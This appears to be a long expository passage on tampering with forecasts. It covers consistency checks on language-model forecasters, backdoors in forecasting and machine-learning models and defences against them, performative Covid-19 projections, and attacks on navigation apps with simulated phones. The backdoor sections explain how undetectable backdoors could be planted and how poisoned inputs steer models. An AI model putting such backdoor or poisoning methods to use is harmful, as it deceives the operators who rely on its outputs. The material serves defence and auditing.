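Some errors are visible without a second forecaster. If a system gives a bank a 94 per cent chance of a run and, asked separately, a 94 per cent chance of no run, at least one answer must be wrong, because the two should add up to 100 per cent. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned ten such rules into automatic tests. One tests whether the chance of two events both happening equals the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first.

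Inconsistent probabilities allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a model forecast the next day's return on a stock. The model put the chance of a small fall at 40.00 per cent and of a small rise at 38.33 per cent, but the chance of either at 81.67 per cent. The two parts add up to only 78.33 per cent. Someone who bought a bet paying one dollar on each part and sold one on the whole, at the model's odds, would gain 3.3 cents in every case.

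Andrews and Sarkar used the largest guaranteed profit as a measure of inconsistency and compared 15 models on 100 cases. The models' average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar staked. Their Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216. The more consistent models also tended to be more accurate, but a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still inaccurate, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent.

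Paleka and colleagues found that violations of some rules predict accuracy much better than violations of others. On questions from forecasting platforms, violations of the conditional-probability rule correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100 per cent, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions made from news articles. They tested only a few models, all now old. A forecaster that always answers 50 per cent also passes several of the tests.

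These studies did not test manipulated forecasts, but the rules suggest what the checks could catch. An attacker who changes one answer but not the related ones creates a contradiction. A planted article that leads the model to predict a company's failure should shift all the related answers together, so they may still fit. The check can also fail when forecasts determine policy. In the earlier example, someone falsely raised the forecast risk of overloaded hospitals without restrictions from 30 to 80 per cent, which made the ministry impose restrictions. The overall risk must equal the average of the risks with and without restrictions, weighted by the chance of each policy. Since restrictions are now certain, the false 80 per cent has a weight of zero and does not break the rule.

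Violations are also too common in honest systems to prove tampering. Andrews and Sarkar found that adding a real news headline to the question made one model's forecasts less consistent, and that irrelevant details could increase inconsistency tenfold. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to read a forecaster's answers and reasoning on related questions and adjust them together. This reduced inconsistency by 82 to 90 per cent and improved the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes earlier work in which training on outcomes reduced violations unintentionally. Honest violations may therefore become rarer, which would make the remaining violations better evidence of tampering. But a second model that adjusts answers could also remove a contradiction caused by tampering, so an auditor should keep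 the original answers.

### Searching for backdoors

A model with a backdoor forecasts normally until the trigger appears, so an auditor may have to look inside the model to find it. In *TIMEGUARD*, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapted thirteen existing defences to models that forecast several linked series, and most gave little protection against attacks such as BackTime. Many filters judge all the series in a stretch of data together, so they miss the few that were altered. Others look for examples that a model learns unusually fast, but forecasting models soon learned the altered and clean examples equally well. The best detector of triggers in live inputs scored 0.55 on average, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

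TimeGuard, the team's own defence, judges each series separately while the model is training. It starts with a small pool of data that pass two tests:

- **Predicting backwards.** A second model tries to reconstruct the past from the future. An attacker plants a link from the trigger to the false future, which need not work in reverse, so TimeGuard prefers data that the second model reconstructs well.
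- **Comparing neighbours.** Successful backdoors tend to need many similar altered examples, so TimeGuard avoids data that closely resemble many other stretches.

The forecasting model first trains on this pool. TimeGuard then gradually expands the pool to half the data. It considers only examples with few close neighbours and adds those that the model predicts well.

On one traffic dataset, BackTime's triggers brought an undefended model's forecasts to an average distance of 14.2 from the attacker's target. TimeGuard increased that distance to 39.3, while the best earlier defence reached 22.4 and needed data already known to be clean. The error on normal inputs rose only from 17.6 to 18.0. When the researchers gave the attacker knowledge of both tests, TimeGuard still doubled the distance, from 15.3 to 30.6. The gain was much smaller on data from an electricity transformer, where the distance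 rose from 0.81 to 1.44 and the error on normal inputs rose by 14 per cent. A forecast far from the attacker's target can also still be inaccurate, since it can miss both the target and the truth.

Training with TimeGuard took 1.58 times as long, but forecasting was no slower. The operator needs the training data and control of the training, so they cannot use TimeGuard to clean a finished model bought from a supplier. Nguyen and colleagues recommend combining TimeGuard with checks on where the data came from.

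### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

For some models, a better search program would not help. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company can plant a backdoor and then sell applicants small changes that guarantee approval, perhaps to the last digits of the requested amount.

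They proved two main results, for auditors with different levels of access. In the first, the auditor can submit applications and see the answers but cannot look inside the model. Only an input that contains a valid digital signature triggers the backdoor. Without the secret key, no efficient program (one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The construction works for any model, as long as nobody can forge the signatures.

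The second result holds even if the auditor has the complete model and its training data, but it covers only certain training methods. One of these, random Fourier features, passes the inputs through many randomly chosen functions and then learns how to combine the results. The attacker follows the normal procedure on the correct data but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. For random Fourier features, telling these numbers from random ones would require solving a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is hard. A similar result for a simple type of neural network relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden, fully connected group of nodes in a large random graph. The proofs do not show that large language models can have such backdoors.

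Recent advances in code-breaking have not overturned these assumptions. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic's new quantum attack works on lattices with a special algebraic structure. Anthropic found no better attack on lattices without that structure, which the 2022 proof uses. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) also announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but those weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. An attacker could base the signature backdoor on a scheme that is still secure.

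Two later papers limit what the 2022 results mean for defenders. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. If the true relationship between inputs and outcome is close to a straight line, the right forecast for one case is roughly the average of the forecasts for two other cases, equally far away on either side. In a simplified version of the method, the defender picks many such pairs at random, runs the model on them and combines the forecasts. The defender never runs the model on the input that contains the trigger, so the backdoor is not activated. The method does not require access to the model's internals, but the proofs cover only a few kinds of relationship, such as straight lines, polynomials and shallow decision trees.

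The other reply, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), concerns attackers whose secret rule enters the training only through the labels on the data. Such a backdoor works only if training can teach the model the rule, and in that case a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. Kaneko found this pattern in four language models. The defender needs the full model and examples of inputs with the trigger, so the result helps to reconstruct a known backdoor but not to discover one. It also does not apply to attackers who control the random numbers or edit the model directly, as in the 2022 proofs.

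### Rebuilding the model from audited data

An operator who can't rule out a hidden backdoor can train a replacement from data it has checked. The replacement also provides an estimate of the untampered forecast, f₀. Suppose a lender trains ten new models, each with a different random seed, and they give an applicant scores between 7 and 9 per cent, while the model in use gave 20 per cent. The gap is evidence of tampering regardless of how borrowers react to their scores. The comparison works even if the backdoor was used only once, provided the lender stored the exact input, including the trigger.

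If a supplier trains the model, checking the data and the training code is not enough, because the supplier could still choose the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer provide them, that the supplier prove it drew them fairly, or that several servers, at least one of which must be honest, generate them together. The supplier would also have to prove that it ran the agreed program, and producing that proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. If the customer is paying for the supplier's expertise in designing the model, there may be no agreed program to check.

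The audited data must also date from before the tampering. At the radiotherapy centre, false scores changed who received treatment. The later records are genuine and every signature on them would be valid, but a model trained on them would reproduce the false scores.

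## Epidemic forecasts

A forecast of a severe epidemic can persuade people to stay at home, so that fewer fall ill than predicted. The heat-wave example worked the same way, but its numbers were invented. Covid-19 provides real forecasts with known publication dates, along with later death counts. Even so, it is hard to estimate how strong the feedback was, or to tell an exaggerated warning from one that worked.

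### When people react to the forecast itself

In the standard model of an epidemic, everyone is susceptible, infected or removed (recovered or dead). New infections arise in proportion to the number of susceptible people, the number of infected people and the contact rate, and infected people recover or die at a steady rate. Modellers often hold the contact rate fixed. Record and Pershing (2020), in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, let it respond to the forecast. In their version it moves towards a target, at a speed they could vary:

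target contact rate = 1 − 0.8 × (forecast peak)²

Here 1 is the normal contact rate, and the forecast peak is the largest share of the population that the forecaster expects to be infected at once. A forecast peak of 50 per cent leads people to cut their contacts by a fifth. The forecaster calculates the forecast peak from the current contact rate and updates the forecast as that rate changes.

If nobody reacts, the infected share peaks at 67 per cent. If the forecaster published 67 per cent once and everyone reacted immediately, the peak would be 55 per cent. Because the forecaster keeps updating, the forecast and the actual peak meet at a fixed point of about 59 per cent. This peak is about 12 per cent lower than the peak with no reaction, which matches the reduction Record and Pershing found when people responded quickly. Near the fixed point, the feedback strength b is about −0.4.

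When people reacted to current infections instead, the peak fell by only 8 per cent. They also had to react faster, because infections are still low in the early weeks, when caution would help most.

Record and Pershing then made the forecaster consistently wrong by multiplying each forecast by a number between 0.4 and 1.6. The table shows what their equations give when people react very quickly.

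| Forecast multiplied by | Published forecast of the peak | Actual peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 26% | 66% |
| 1 | 59% | 59% |
| 1.6 | 78% | 49% |

The inflated forecast misses by 29 points but leads to the lowest peak. The understated forecast is the least accurate and the most harmful. Record and Pershing ask whether it is still right to publish an accurate forecast if a more dire one would protect more people, and note that trust grows or erodes over a series of forecasts.

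The value of −0.4 follows from the response they assumed and was not measured. Their evidence for that response was a cross-country comparison of government measures with infection levels, which concerns reactions to actual infections. Their starting values also imply that each infected person at first infects ten others, about four times the figure modellers were using for Covid-19 in March 2020.

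### What Report 9 projected

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London published the best-known projections of the pandemic in *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020). The team simulated individual people who met at home, at school, at work and in the wider community. It assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9 per cent of infected people would die.

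| Condition | Projected deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| No measures, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 |
| Mitigation: the sick isolate, their households quarantine and over-70s keep their distance, for a few months | About 250,000 |
| Suppression: everyone keeps their distance whenever intensive-care cases pass a threshold, alongside other measures | About 9,000 to 100,000 over two years |

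Ferguson and colleagues projected 510,000 Covid-19 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments took no action and people did not change their behaviour. They called this scenario unlikely and expected people to adapt even without orders, so the figures were projections rather than forecasts. The team recommended suppression because, even under mitigation, patients would have needed at least eight times as many intensive-care beds as hospitals could provide.

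### How the projections may have changed events

*Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) argues that Report 9 influenced the epidemic through scientific advisers, through ministers and perhaps directly through the public.

The advisers sat on SAGE, the British government's scientific committee for emergencies. At first it listed options without recommending any. By 9 March it was recommending some combination of measures. It first discussed the Imperial paper on 16 March, and on 18 March it advised closing schools at once. Van Basshuysen and colleagues, following the philosopher Jonathan Birch, suggest that one graph plotting demand for intensive-care beds against supply may have shown some members the size of the gap for the first time.

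Ministers abandoned their mitigation strategy on the day Report 9 came out, and within days they had adopted almost everything it recommended.

The direct effect on the public is more speculative, as van Basshuysen and colleagues acknowledge. People who had seen the projections may have followed the rules more strictly, or gone beyond them. For example, under a rule that lets a household meet one other person, the household could see a different friend every night or only ever see the same one. The Imperial model was particularly sensitive to its estimate of how much distancing reduces contacts. If the projections made people more careful, they changed the quantity being estimated, so even a projection that assumes a particular policy can be performative.

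Much else happened in those weeks, so the timing is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had reached their conclusion only in the last few days, after intensive-care data from Italy and Britain led them to double their estimate of the demand for beds. Ministers could see the same Italian hospitals on the news, and many countries had already imposed restrictions. The results had also been informing policy for weeks before they were published on 16 March, so comparing policy before and after that date doesn't isolate the forecast's effect. According to the BBC's *Lack of urgency in government as Covid spread, inquiry told*, Ferguson had emailed the chief medical officer about the danger on 2 February and also wrote to warn a Downing Street adviser.

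Report 9 may have brought forward a decision that was coming anyway. None of these accounts measures by how much.

### What the death toll can settle

The Imperial model's projection of 510,000 deaths assumed that nobody would respond to the epidemic, so, like the heat-wave projection, it can't be checked against what happened. The United Kingdom recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19 by the end of 2023, according to NDTV's *UK's Covid Lockdown Delay Led To 23,000 Excess Deaths* (2025). That is less than half the projected number, and critics have nonetheless treated gaps of this kind as proof that the model was too pessimistic.

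The toll doesn't confirm the model either, even though it is close to the 250,000 deaths projected for mitigation. The country went in and out of lockdown, new variants spread, vaccines arrived, and the count covers almost four years.

Estimates of what would have happened under another policy also come from models. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) concluded that the lockdowns undoubtedly saved lives. The Inquiry also found that locking down on 16 March, a week earlier than the actual lockdown, would have cut first-wave deaths by 48 per cent, or about 23,000, according to *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* by Garden Court North, whose lawyers represent bereaved families at the Inquiry. Johnston's GB News article *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (2026) reports that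 this figure came from modelling by Ferguson's team. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson objected that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as historical fact. Even if the estimate is right, it can't serve as an independent check on Report 9, because the same group produced both.

Some of Report 9's inputs are easier to check. In a 2023 statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Ferguson estimated that the epidemic had been doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March 2020, which was within the range the report explored. He is not a neutral judge, but the doubling time describes how the virus spread before the lockdown, so others can estimate it without modelling what would have happened if the country had done nothing.

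The belief that Imperial had exaggerated may itself have done harm. In autumn 2020, SAGE called for a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown and the government refused. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think the controversy over the earlier projections may have been one reason it refused.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Later forecasts looked only weeks or months ahead, and researchers could score them. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021) screened 386 models, but only seven met its requirements, which included dated copies of past forecasts for at least five countries. For forecasts made in October 2020, the median error in total deaths was 1 per cent one week ahead and 27 per cent twelve weeks ahead. Totals make the errors look small because they include everyone who had died before the forecast.

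Friedman and colleagues found that some models that simulate transmission, including one from Imperial, tended to overestimate substantially, even within the first four weeks. They attribute this to the models letting infections keep doubling, while real people and governments reacted to the worsening situation. However, the Imperial model, which is not the one behind Report 9, assumed in its main scenario that people's movements and the government's measures would stay the same. Part of its error may therefore be because it was making a projection rather than a forecast. Friedman and colleagues also had a stake in the comparison because they belonged to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle, whose own model ranked as one of the two most accurate at twelve weeks.

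In *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022) analysed 490,210 forecasts from 61 models of weekly deaths in the United States. Models that only fitted curves to past data did well up to about a month ahead. Beyond that, models that simulated transmission did better, especially if the modellers reset them to match the latest data before each forecast. As far as Rahmandad and colleagues could establish, only one model simulated how people's behaviour responds to the epidemic.

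To test whether reactions to deaths mattered, researchers built a very simple model in which transmission falls as recent deaths rise and recovers as deaths decline. It was the second most accurate model for forecasts more than five weeks ahead. Without the reaction to deaths, it did worse than most of the other models. However, the researchers built it after the events and acknowledge that hindsight probably helped.

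A forecaster who assumed that deaths would stay at their latest level also beat many of the models. Rahmandad and colleagues attribute this to the same feedback. People become careful when deaths rise, which shrinks the epidemic, and relax when deaths fall, which lets it grow again. Over time, each infected person infects about one other, so deaths change slowly.

### The behaviour-based models of 2026

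*Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) treats distancing as a choice. More people keep their distance when doing so benefits them more than carrying on as normal, and the benefit is greater when infections are common. If a share x of the population keeps its distance, the transmission rate is (1 − x) times its usual value. The researchers estimated the strength of these incentives from Covid-19 hospital data for four American states.

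Two versions of the model, one with behaviour and one without, trained on 120 days of data and then forecast the next 60 and 90 days. In Texas, Arizona and California, the version with behaviour had errors 31 to 56 per cent smaller. In Colorado, the two were about equally accurate at 60 days, and the version without behaviour was slightly better at 90. Seasonal changes in transmission were enough to produce a second wave there, so there was less for behaviour to explain.

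Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *SL-BiLEM*, multiply a baseline transmission rate by separate factors for official policy, media coverage and people's compliance. Their program learns compliance from case numbers, assuming that people never become less careful as the risk rises and that they change their habits gradually. In a controlled test, they trained it on periods with only mild advice and then introduced a strict lockdown. Its error rose by 53 per cent, compared with 1,142 per cent for a neural network without these assumptions. The real outbreaks they used were small, including two weeks on a cruise ship and two weeks at a boarding school.

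A language model can supply the policy and media factors by reading documents and news, but planted articles could then affect the forecast. In one comparison, the forecast error was 116 per cent higher without policy information than with hand-checked information, which suggests that a false report of a lockdown could distort the forecast considerably. Wang and colleagues didn't test the effect of false reports.

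### Reacting to the epidemic or to the forecast

In the models from Rahmandad's and Hong's teams, people respond to deaths or infections, not to published forecasts. That response is well documented, and van Basshuysen and colleagues cite studies showing that people in many places reduced their contacts before any order required it. If people react only to the epidemic, b is zero, however much their behaviour changes. A forecaster who ignores the reaction will predict too many deaths, but publishing the forecast will not affect how many people die.

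Suppose a forecast of 10,000 deaths precedes 4,000 actual deaths. If b, the change in deaths per additional death forecast, is zero, the forecaster could have published 4,000 and been right. If b is −0.5, publishing 4,000 would have led to 7,000 deaths. The records would look the same in both cases, and also if someone had inflated the forecast. The overestimates that Friedman and colleagues found are therefore not evidence that the forecasts were self-negating.

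Wang and colleagues come closest to separating the two kinds of reaction, because their media factor can include public health announcements. But the factor does not distinguish a published forecast from a news story about a full hospital.

*Performative Power in Science* (van Basshuysen) proposes isolating a forecast's effect by estimating what would have happened if nobody had issued it. One possible method is to compare the region that received the forecast with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other regions whose epidemics followed the same course before the forecast came out. If contacts between people then fall further in the region than in the mix, the forecast may be the reason. But this works only if the forecast didn't reach the other regions too. Report 9 covered Britain and the United States, described its results as equally applicable to most high-income countries, and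 made headlines, so a comparable region that it hadn't reached would be hard to find.

### An inflated and an honest forecast, both followed by few deaths

An official who exaggerated an epidemic forecast to save lives, as in the flood example, would still be manipulating it. Van Basshuysen and colleagues accept that a model's influence may count in its favour afterwards, but they reject distorting a model to obtain that influence. The philosophers Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard argue that influencing events is never a legitimate purpose for a model, because scientists would then be deciding for the public which outcome is desirable.

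In a hypothetical case, two regions each publish a projection of 10,000 deaths. People in both regions take precautions, and 1,000 die in each. The northern region published its model's unaltered result. The southern region's model would have projected 4,000 deaths, but an official multiplied the assumed fatality rate by 2.5. Because the death counts are identical, an auditor needs other records to tell which projection was manipulated.

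The death counts can test only the projections for measures the regions later adopted, so both offices need to have published those projections beforehand. The northern model might have projected about 1,000 deaths under those measures, while the altered southern model would have projected 2,500. As in the earlier example of hospital restrictions, the test fails if the official changed only the projection for no action.

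The auditor can rerun each model from its archived code and inputs. *CovidSim Report 9*, by Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon, describes the files Imperial archived for this purpose. The files have a certificate from CODECHECK, a scheme in which someone else reruns the code behind published results. In the south, a rerun would reproduce the forecast of 10,000 because the false fatality rate is among the inputs, so the auditor also has to compare the inputs with the evidence available at the time. For Report 9, that evidence put the fatality rate between 0.4 and 1.4 per cent, with a central estimate of 0.9. Multiplying the central estimate by 2.5 gives 2.25 per cent, far outside the range. But an official could have chosen 1.4 per cent, which would have raised the projection from 510,000 to about 790,000, and defended the choice as caution.

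Contact surveys or phone location data show how careful people were. Given these measurements, the northern model should predict about 1,000 deaths and the altered southern model 2,500. The measurements must be independent of the epidemic data. Hong and colleagues infer distancing from hospital numbers. If a model with an inflated fatality rate were fitted that way, the 1,500 predicted deaths that did not occur could be wrongly attributed to especially careful behaviour.

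A similar region that took few precautions gives a rough idea of how many people would have died in the south if it had done the same. If 3,500 people died in that region, the original forecast of 4,000 deaths for the south looks more plausible than a forecast of 10,000. Differences in age, housing or the date of the first cases could also explain part of the gap between the two regions, so it is better to compare the south with several such regions.

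An honest modeller could have entered the same wrong fatality rate after misreading early data from abroad. To call the southern figure manipulated, the auditor also needs a record of who changed the rate, when, and what reason they gave.

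## Traffic forecasts

If checking forecasts against outcomes can expose tampering anywhere that people react to forecasts, it should work for traffic, because a navigation service learns within the hour how long a drive took and makes thousands of similar forecasts every day. An epidemic forecaster, by comparison, may wait months for an outcome and then have only one epidemic to learn from.

### Consistent route guidance

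Traffic engineers have studied self-negating forecasts for decades. In *The Anticipatory Route Guidance Problem*, Bottom, Kachani and Perakis (2006) distinguish services that report current travel times from services that predict conditions at the time drivers will reach each road. A prediction that few drivers receive hardly affects traffic, but one that many receive can crowd a smaller road and make traffic worse than it would be without guidance. Guidance is consistent if drivers still experience the predicted conditions after reacting to it.

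Their paper builds on a framework that Jon Bottom proposed in 2000. It consists of three maps, in the mathematical sense of functions:

- The **loading map** turns drivers' route choices into road conditions, such as travel times.
- The **guidance map** turns road conditions into messages.
- The **routing map** turns messages into route choices.

Together, the three maps turn one set of route choices into another. Guidance is consistent when the route choices that come out are the same as those that went in, which is the traffic version of the fixed point m(f) = f.

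In an invented example, 4,000 drivers choose between a main road and a back road. The main road takes 15 + 5x minutes when x thousand drivers use it, and the back road takes 15 + 15y minutes when y thousand do. Normally 3,000 drivers take the main road and 1,000 take the back road, and both routes take 30 minutes. One evening an accident adds 12 minutes to the main road. If a traffic app shows the main road as slower, 100 drivers switch to the back road for each minute of difference.

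| Published times (main, back) | Drivers (main, back) | Actual times (main, back) | Average drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 and 1,000 | 42 and 30 | 39.0 |
| 42 and 30, ignoring reactions | 1,800 and 2,200 | 36 and 48 | 42.6 |
| 40 and 36, consistent | 2,600 and 1,400 | 40 and 36 | 38.6 |

In the second row, drivers overreact and the jam moves to the back road. If g is the published gap between the two roads, the actual gap is 12 − 2g, so b is −2 and the fixed point is a gap of 4 minutes. Because b is below −1, a service that kept publishing the latest gap would have all 4,000 drivers switching back and forth between the roads within three rounds.

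Bottom and colleagues avoid these swings by simulating drivers' reactions before publishing anything. Their program starts with a guess about route choices, works out how drivers would respond, and moves the guess all the way to that response. It then repeats the process with smaller moves, going half of the way to the new response on the second step, a third of the way on the third, and so on. In the example, the estimated number of drivers on the back road goes from 1,000 to 2,200, then to 1,100, and then to 1,400, which is the consistent number.

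The paper proves that consistent guidance exists if travel times rise smoothly enough with traffic, but it does not prove that this averaging always finds it. On a simulated network of 14 road links, the mismatch between assumed and resulting route choices fell quickly and levelled off by about the fiftieth round. The mismatch stayed above zero, partly because some of the simulated drivers received no guidance.

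If an honest service ignores how drivers react to its forecasts, they will be off by 6 minutes on one road and 18 on the other. As with the heat-wave projection, errors like these are a reason to suspect tampering only if the service normally publishes consistent guidance.

### One false report, two effects

Now suppose there is no accident, but someone convinces the service that there is one. The service publishes the same guidance as before, 40 minutes for the main road and 36 for the back road, and 400 drivers switch. The main road then takes 28 minutes and the back road 36.

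On the main road, the false report was self-negating. The tampering raised the forecast from 30 minutes to 40, so some drivers avoided the road and the trip took 28 minutes, 2 less than usual. The forecast was therefore off by 12 minutes, more than the 10 the tampering had added.

The forecast for the back road is exactly right. The tampering raised it from 30 to 36 minutes, and the diverted drivers raised the actual time by the same amount. Drivers who followed the advice arrive when the app predicted and appear to have saved 4 minutes by leaving the main road. In fact they lost 8 minutes, and the 1,000 people who always use the back road lost 6.

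| Measurement | False jam on the main road | Real congestion on the back road |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds of drivers still on the main road | Exposes it | Misses it |
| Cameras or road sensors on the main road | Exposes it, even if every app user has left | Misses it |
| Travel times on the back road | Misses it | Shows the delay, but the delay matches the forecast |
| Arrival times of drivers who took the advice | Misses it | Makes the advice look accurate |
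| Traffic counts on both roads, compared with a normal day and the log of reroutings | Shows that drivers left a clear road | Shows how much traffic the advice added |

The match on the back road is exact only because this service predicts drivers' reactions perfectly. A service that ignored them would at first publish a time that was too short. Once it had measured the new jam, its live map would be correct about the back road but would not show what caused the jam.

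Speed readings can show within minutes that a report of current traffic is wrong, but they can't do the same for a forecast of a jam an hour ahead, like the delayed false jams in the backdoor research described earlier. By the time that hour arrives, drivers have already changed their plans, and the operator can say the road is clear because the warning worked.

### Simulated cars and false alerts

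The best-documented attack on a live service targeted Waze, a navigation app that estimates traffic from its users' phones. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) used software that imitated phones to send Waze the positions of cars that did not exist. To avoid misleading real drivers, they ran their tests on remote roads in the early morning and stopped if another user came near.

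On an empty road, one slow simulated car could create a jam on Waze's map. The car had to travel below about 40 miles an hour on a highway, 20 on a local road or 15 on a residential street. When fast and slow cars were both present, Waze gave extra weight to the larger group. Under the formula Wang and colleagues inferred, three simulated cars at 10 miles an hour and two real ones at 65 would produce an estimate of about 19 miles an hour, compared with a plain average of 32.

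A false jam lasted 25 to 30 minutes if nobody else drove past. Once the estimated speed returned to normal, the jam disappeared within 2 to 5 minutes. The attackers kept a jam on the map throughout a 50-minute test by sending three slow simulated cars past every ten minutes, along with two fast ones that stood in for honest drivers.

The self-correction therefore depends on honest drivers outnumbering fake ones, but a false report of a jam steers honest drivers away. Because the test roads were empty, the experiment shows how long an attacker can control the report but not how real traffic would respond.

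False accident reports were even easier to create than false jams. Each lasted about half an hour, and two users in a row had to report "not there" to remove it. Unlike the false jams, the false accidents also appeared on Google Maps.

In February 2020, the artist Simon Weckert showed that an attacker can fake a traffic jam without special software. He pulled a handcart holding 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps changed an empty street from green to red.

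In *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2020) studied how false alerts could affect traffic across a whole city. They first showed 3,301 people a text message about an accident and asked them to rate, from 0 to 10, how likely they would be to avoid the road. Of these, 89 per cent answered 6 or higher, though people may act differently when driving. The researchers then simulated a day of traffic in Chicago with false alerts about ten stretches of road.

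When half the drivers obeyed the alerts, 9.28 per cent of all drivers had longer trips and 7.33 per cent had shorter ones. When the targets were chosen at random, the shares were nearly equal, at 5.49 and 5.57 per cent, so an operator who only compared the number of late and early arrivals could easily miss the attack. Individual delays could still be severe, with about 1,100 trips taking at least an hour longer when a quarter of drivers obeyed and about 29,300 when three quarters did. When all ten targets were in the business district, the effects reached streets 2 kilometres away.

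These figures probably overstate the damage from a false jam on a navigation app. The simulated alerts lasted 24 hours, and the same share of drivers kept obeying them even though the targeted roads had cleared. The simulation includes the real congestion on other roads but leaves out how speed readings could correct the false alert.

### False closures in 2025 and 2026

That correction failed during recent Google Maps faults that showed false road closures. News reports describe the faults as technical errors, not attacks, but drivers respond to a false closure the same way whatever its cause.

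On 29 May 2025, at the start of a holiday weekend, Google Maps wrongly showed motorways across Germany as closed. Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany* lists Berlin, Düsseldorf and Dortmund among the affected areas. Drivers left the motorways and jammed smaller roads. According to TechSpot's *German roads thrown into chaos after Google Maps mislabels highways as closed*, Apple Maps, Waze and ordinary traffic reports all showed the motorways moving freely, so anyone who checked a second source could see the error.

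For more than half a day on 10 March 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed part of the A3 motorway near Wiesbaden as closed. The State Capital of Wiesbaden's *False Report Circulated for Hours* describes heavy extra traffic in the city at rush hour. The city's head of transport said Google should correct such errors within minutes.

In September, Google Maps sent drivers off the A9 in Scotland, which was open, and onto a single-lane road through three villages. Some had to reverse to get out, and users reported problems for days after Google said it had fixed the fault (deCourville, 2026, *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland*). Loupia (2026), in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*, reports that the traffic paralysed the villages for a whole weekend and that some residents could not leave their homes.

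In all three cases, evidence against the closure was available almost at once because cars were still using the road, but getting the service to act on it took longer. A false closure may also be harder to correct than a false jam, because the app stops sending drivers down the road, leaving fewer phones there to report normal speeds.

One safeguard is to let reports expire. Google Maps normally asks other users to confirm an incident and removes it if nobody does. *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* (McNeal, 2026) describes a fault in October that kept old reports on the map for hours or days, apparently in particular areas such as Chicago. Expiry also offers little protection against an attacker who can confirm a false report from other simulated phones.

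### Defences against poisoned traffic data

Raponi, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2020), in *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps*, consider both false jams and the reverse attack, in which fake fast cars make a jammed road look clear. The reverse attack sends more drivers into the jam, so it is self-negating too. They discuss six countermeasures but did not test them:

- Phones can compare their satellite position with signals from mobile phone masts. This protects honest users whose location someone else is falsifying, but an attacker can switch it off on his own phones.
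- The service can check reported positions against motion sensors, nearby masts and internet addresses. An attacker then has to falsify all of them consistently.
- It can look for sudden changes, such as a group of phones that jumps to a distant city. A road that jams within minutes is also suspicious, although a real accident looks the same.
- It can tie each phone to one verified person, which requires companies to share private data.
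- It can give users trust scores, but an attacker's phones can vouch for each other.
- It can compare phone data with a city's own traffic sensors, which are costly and which an attacker might also hack.

City sensors are the most useful for checking outcomes because they keep measuring the main road after the app's users have left it. However, they do not show who caused the extra traffic on the back road.

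Wang and colleagues propose that phones record when they are physically near one another. Over time, these encounters link real phones into a densely connected network. Simulated cars can join this network only through the few real phones their owner has, so they form a separate cluster that the service can find. Weckert's 99 phones were real, so this defence would probably not have stopped him.

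A navigation company can also measure how traffic responds to its advice by deliberately changing that advice, as in the intervention tests described earlier. Slashdot's *Why Google Told Drivers to Drive a Longer Way On Purpose* (2026) describes an experiment, published in June, in which Google researchers rerouted a small share of drivers in ten American cities to spread traffic more evenly. This kind of test could show how much of the congestion on a back road comes from the app. Few outsiders could run one, because they don't control the advice.

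### What the share of rerouted drivers can tell

Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask how well a model trained on some users will work for everyone when users react to its predictions. In one of their examples, a company tests a routing app on selected drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. If m of the n test drivers change their route because of the predictions, m/n is the response rate. With 95 per cent confidence, the share s of all drivers who would react is below

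m/n + 1.645 × √[(m/n)(1 − m/n)/n]

If 200 of 2,000 test drivers reroute, s is below about 11.1 per cent. This assumes that the test drivers are a random sample of all drivers, which may not be true if they all come from one city.

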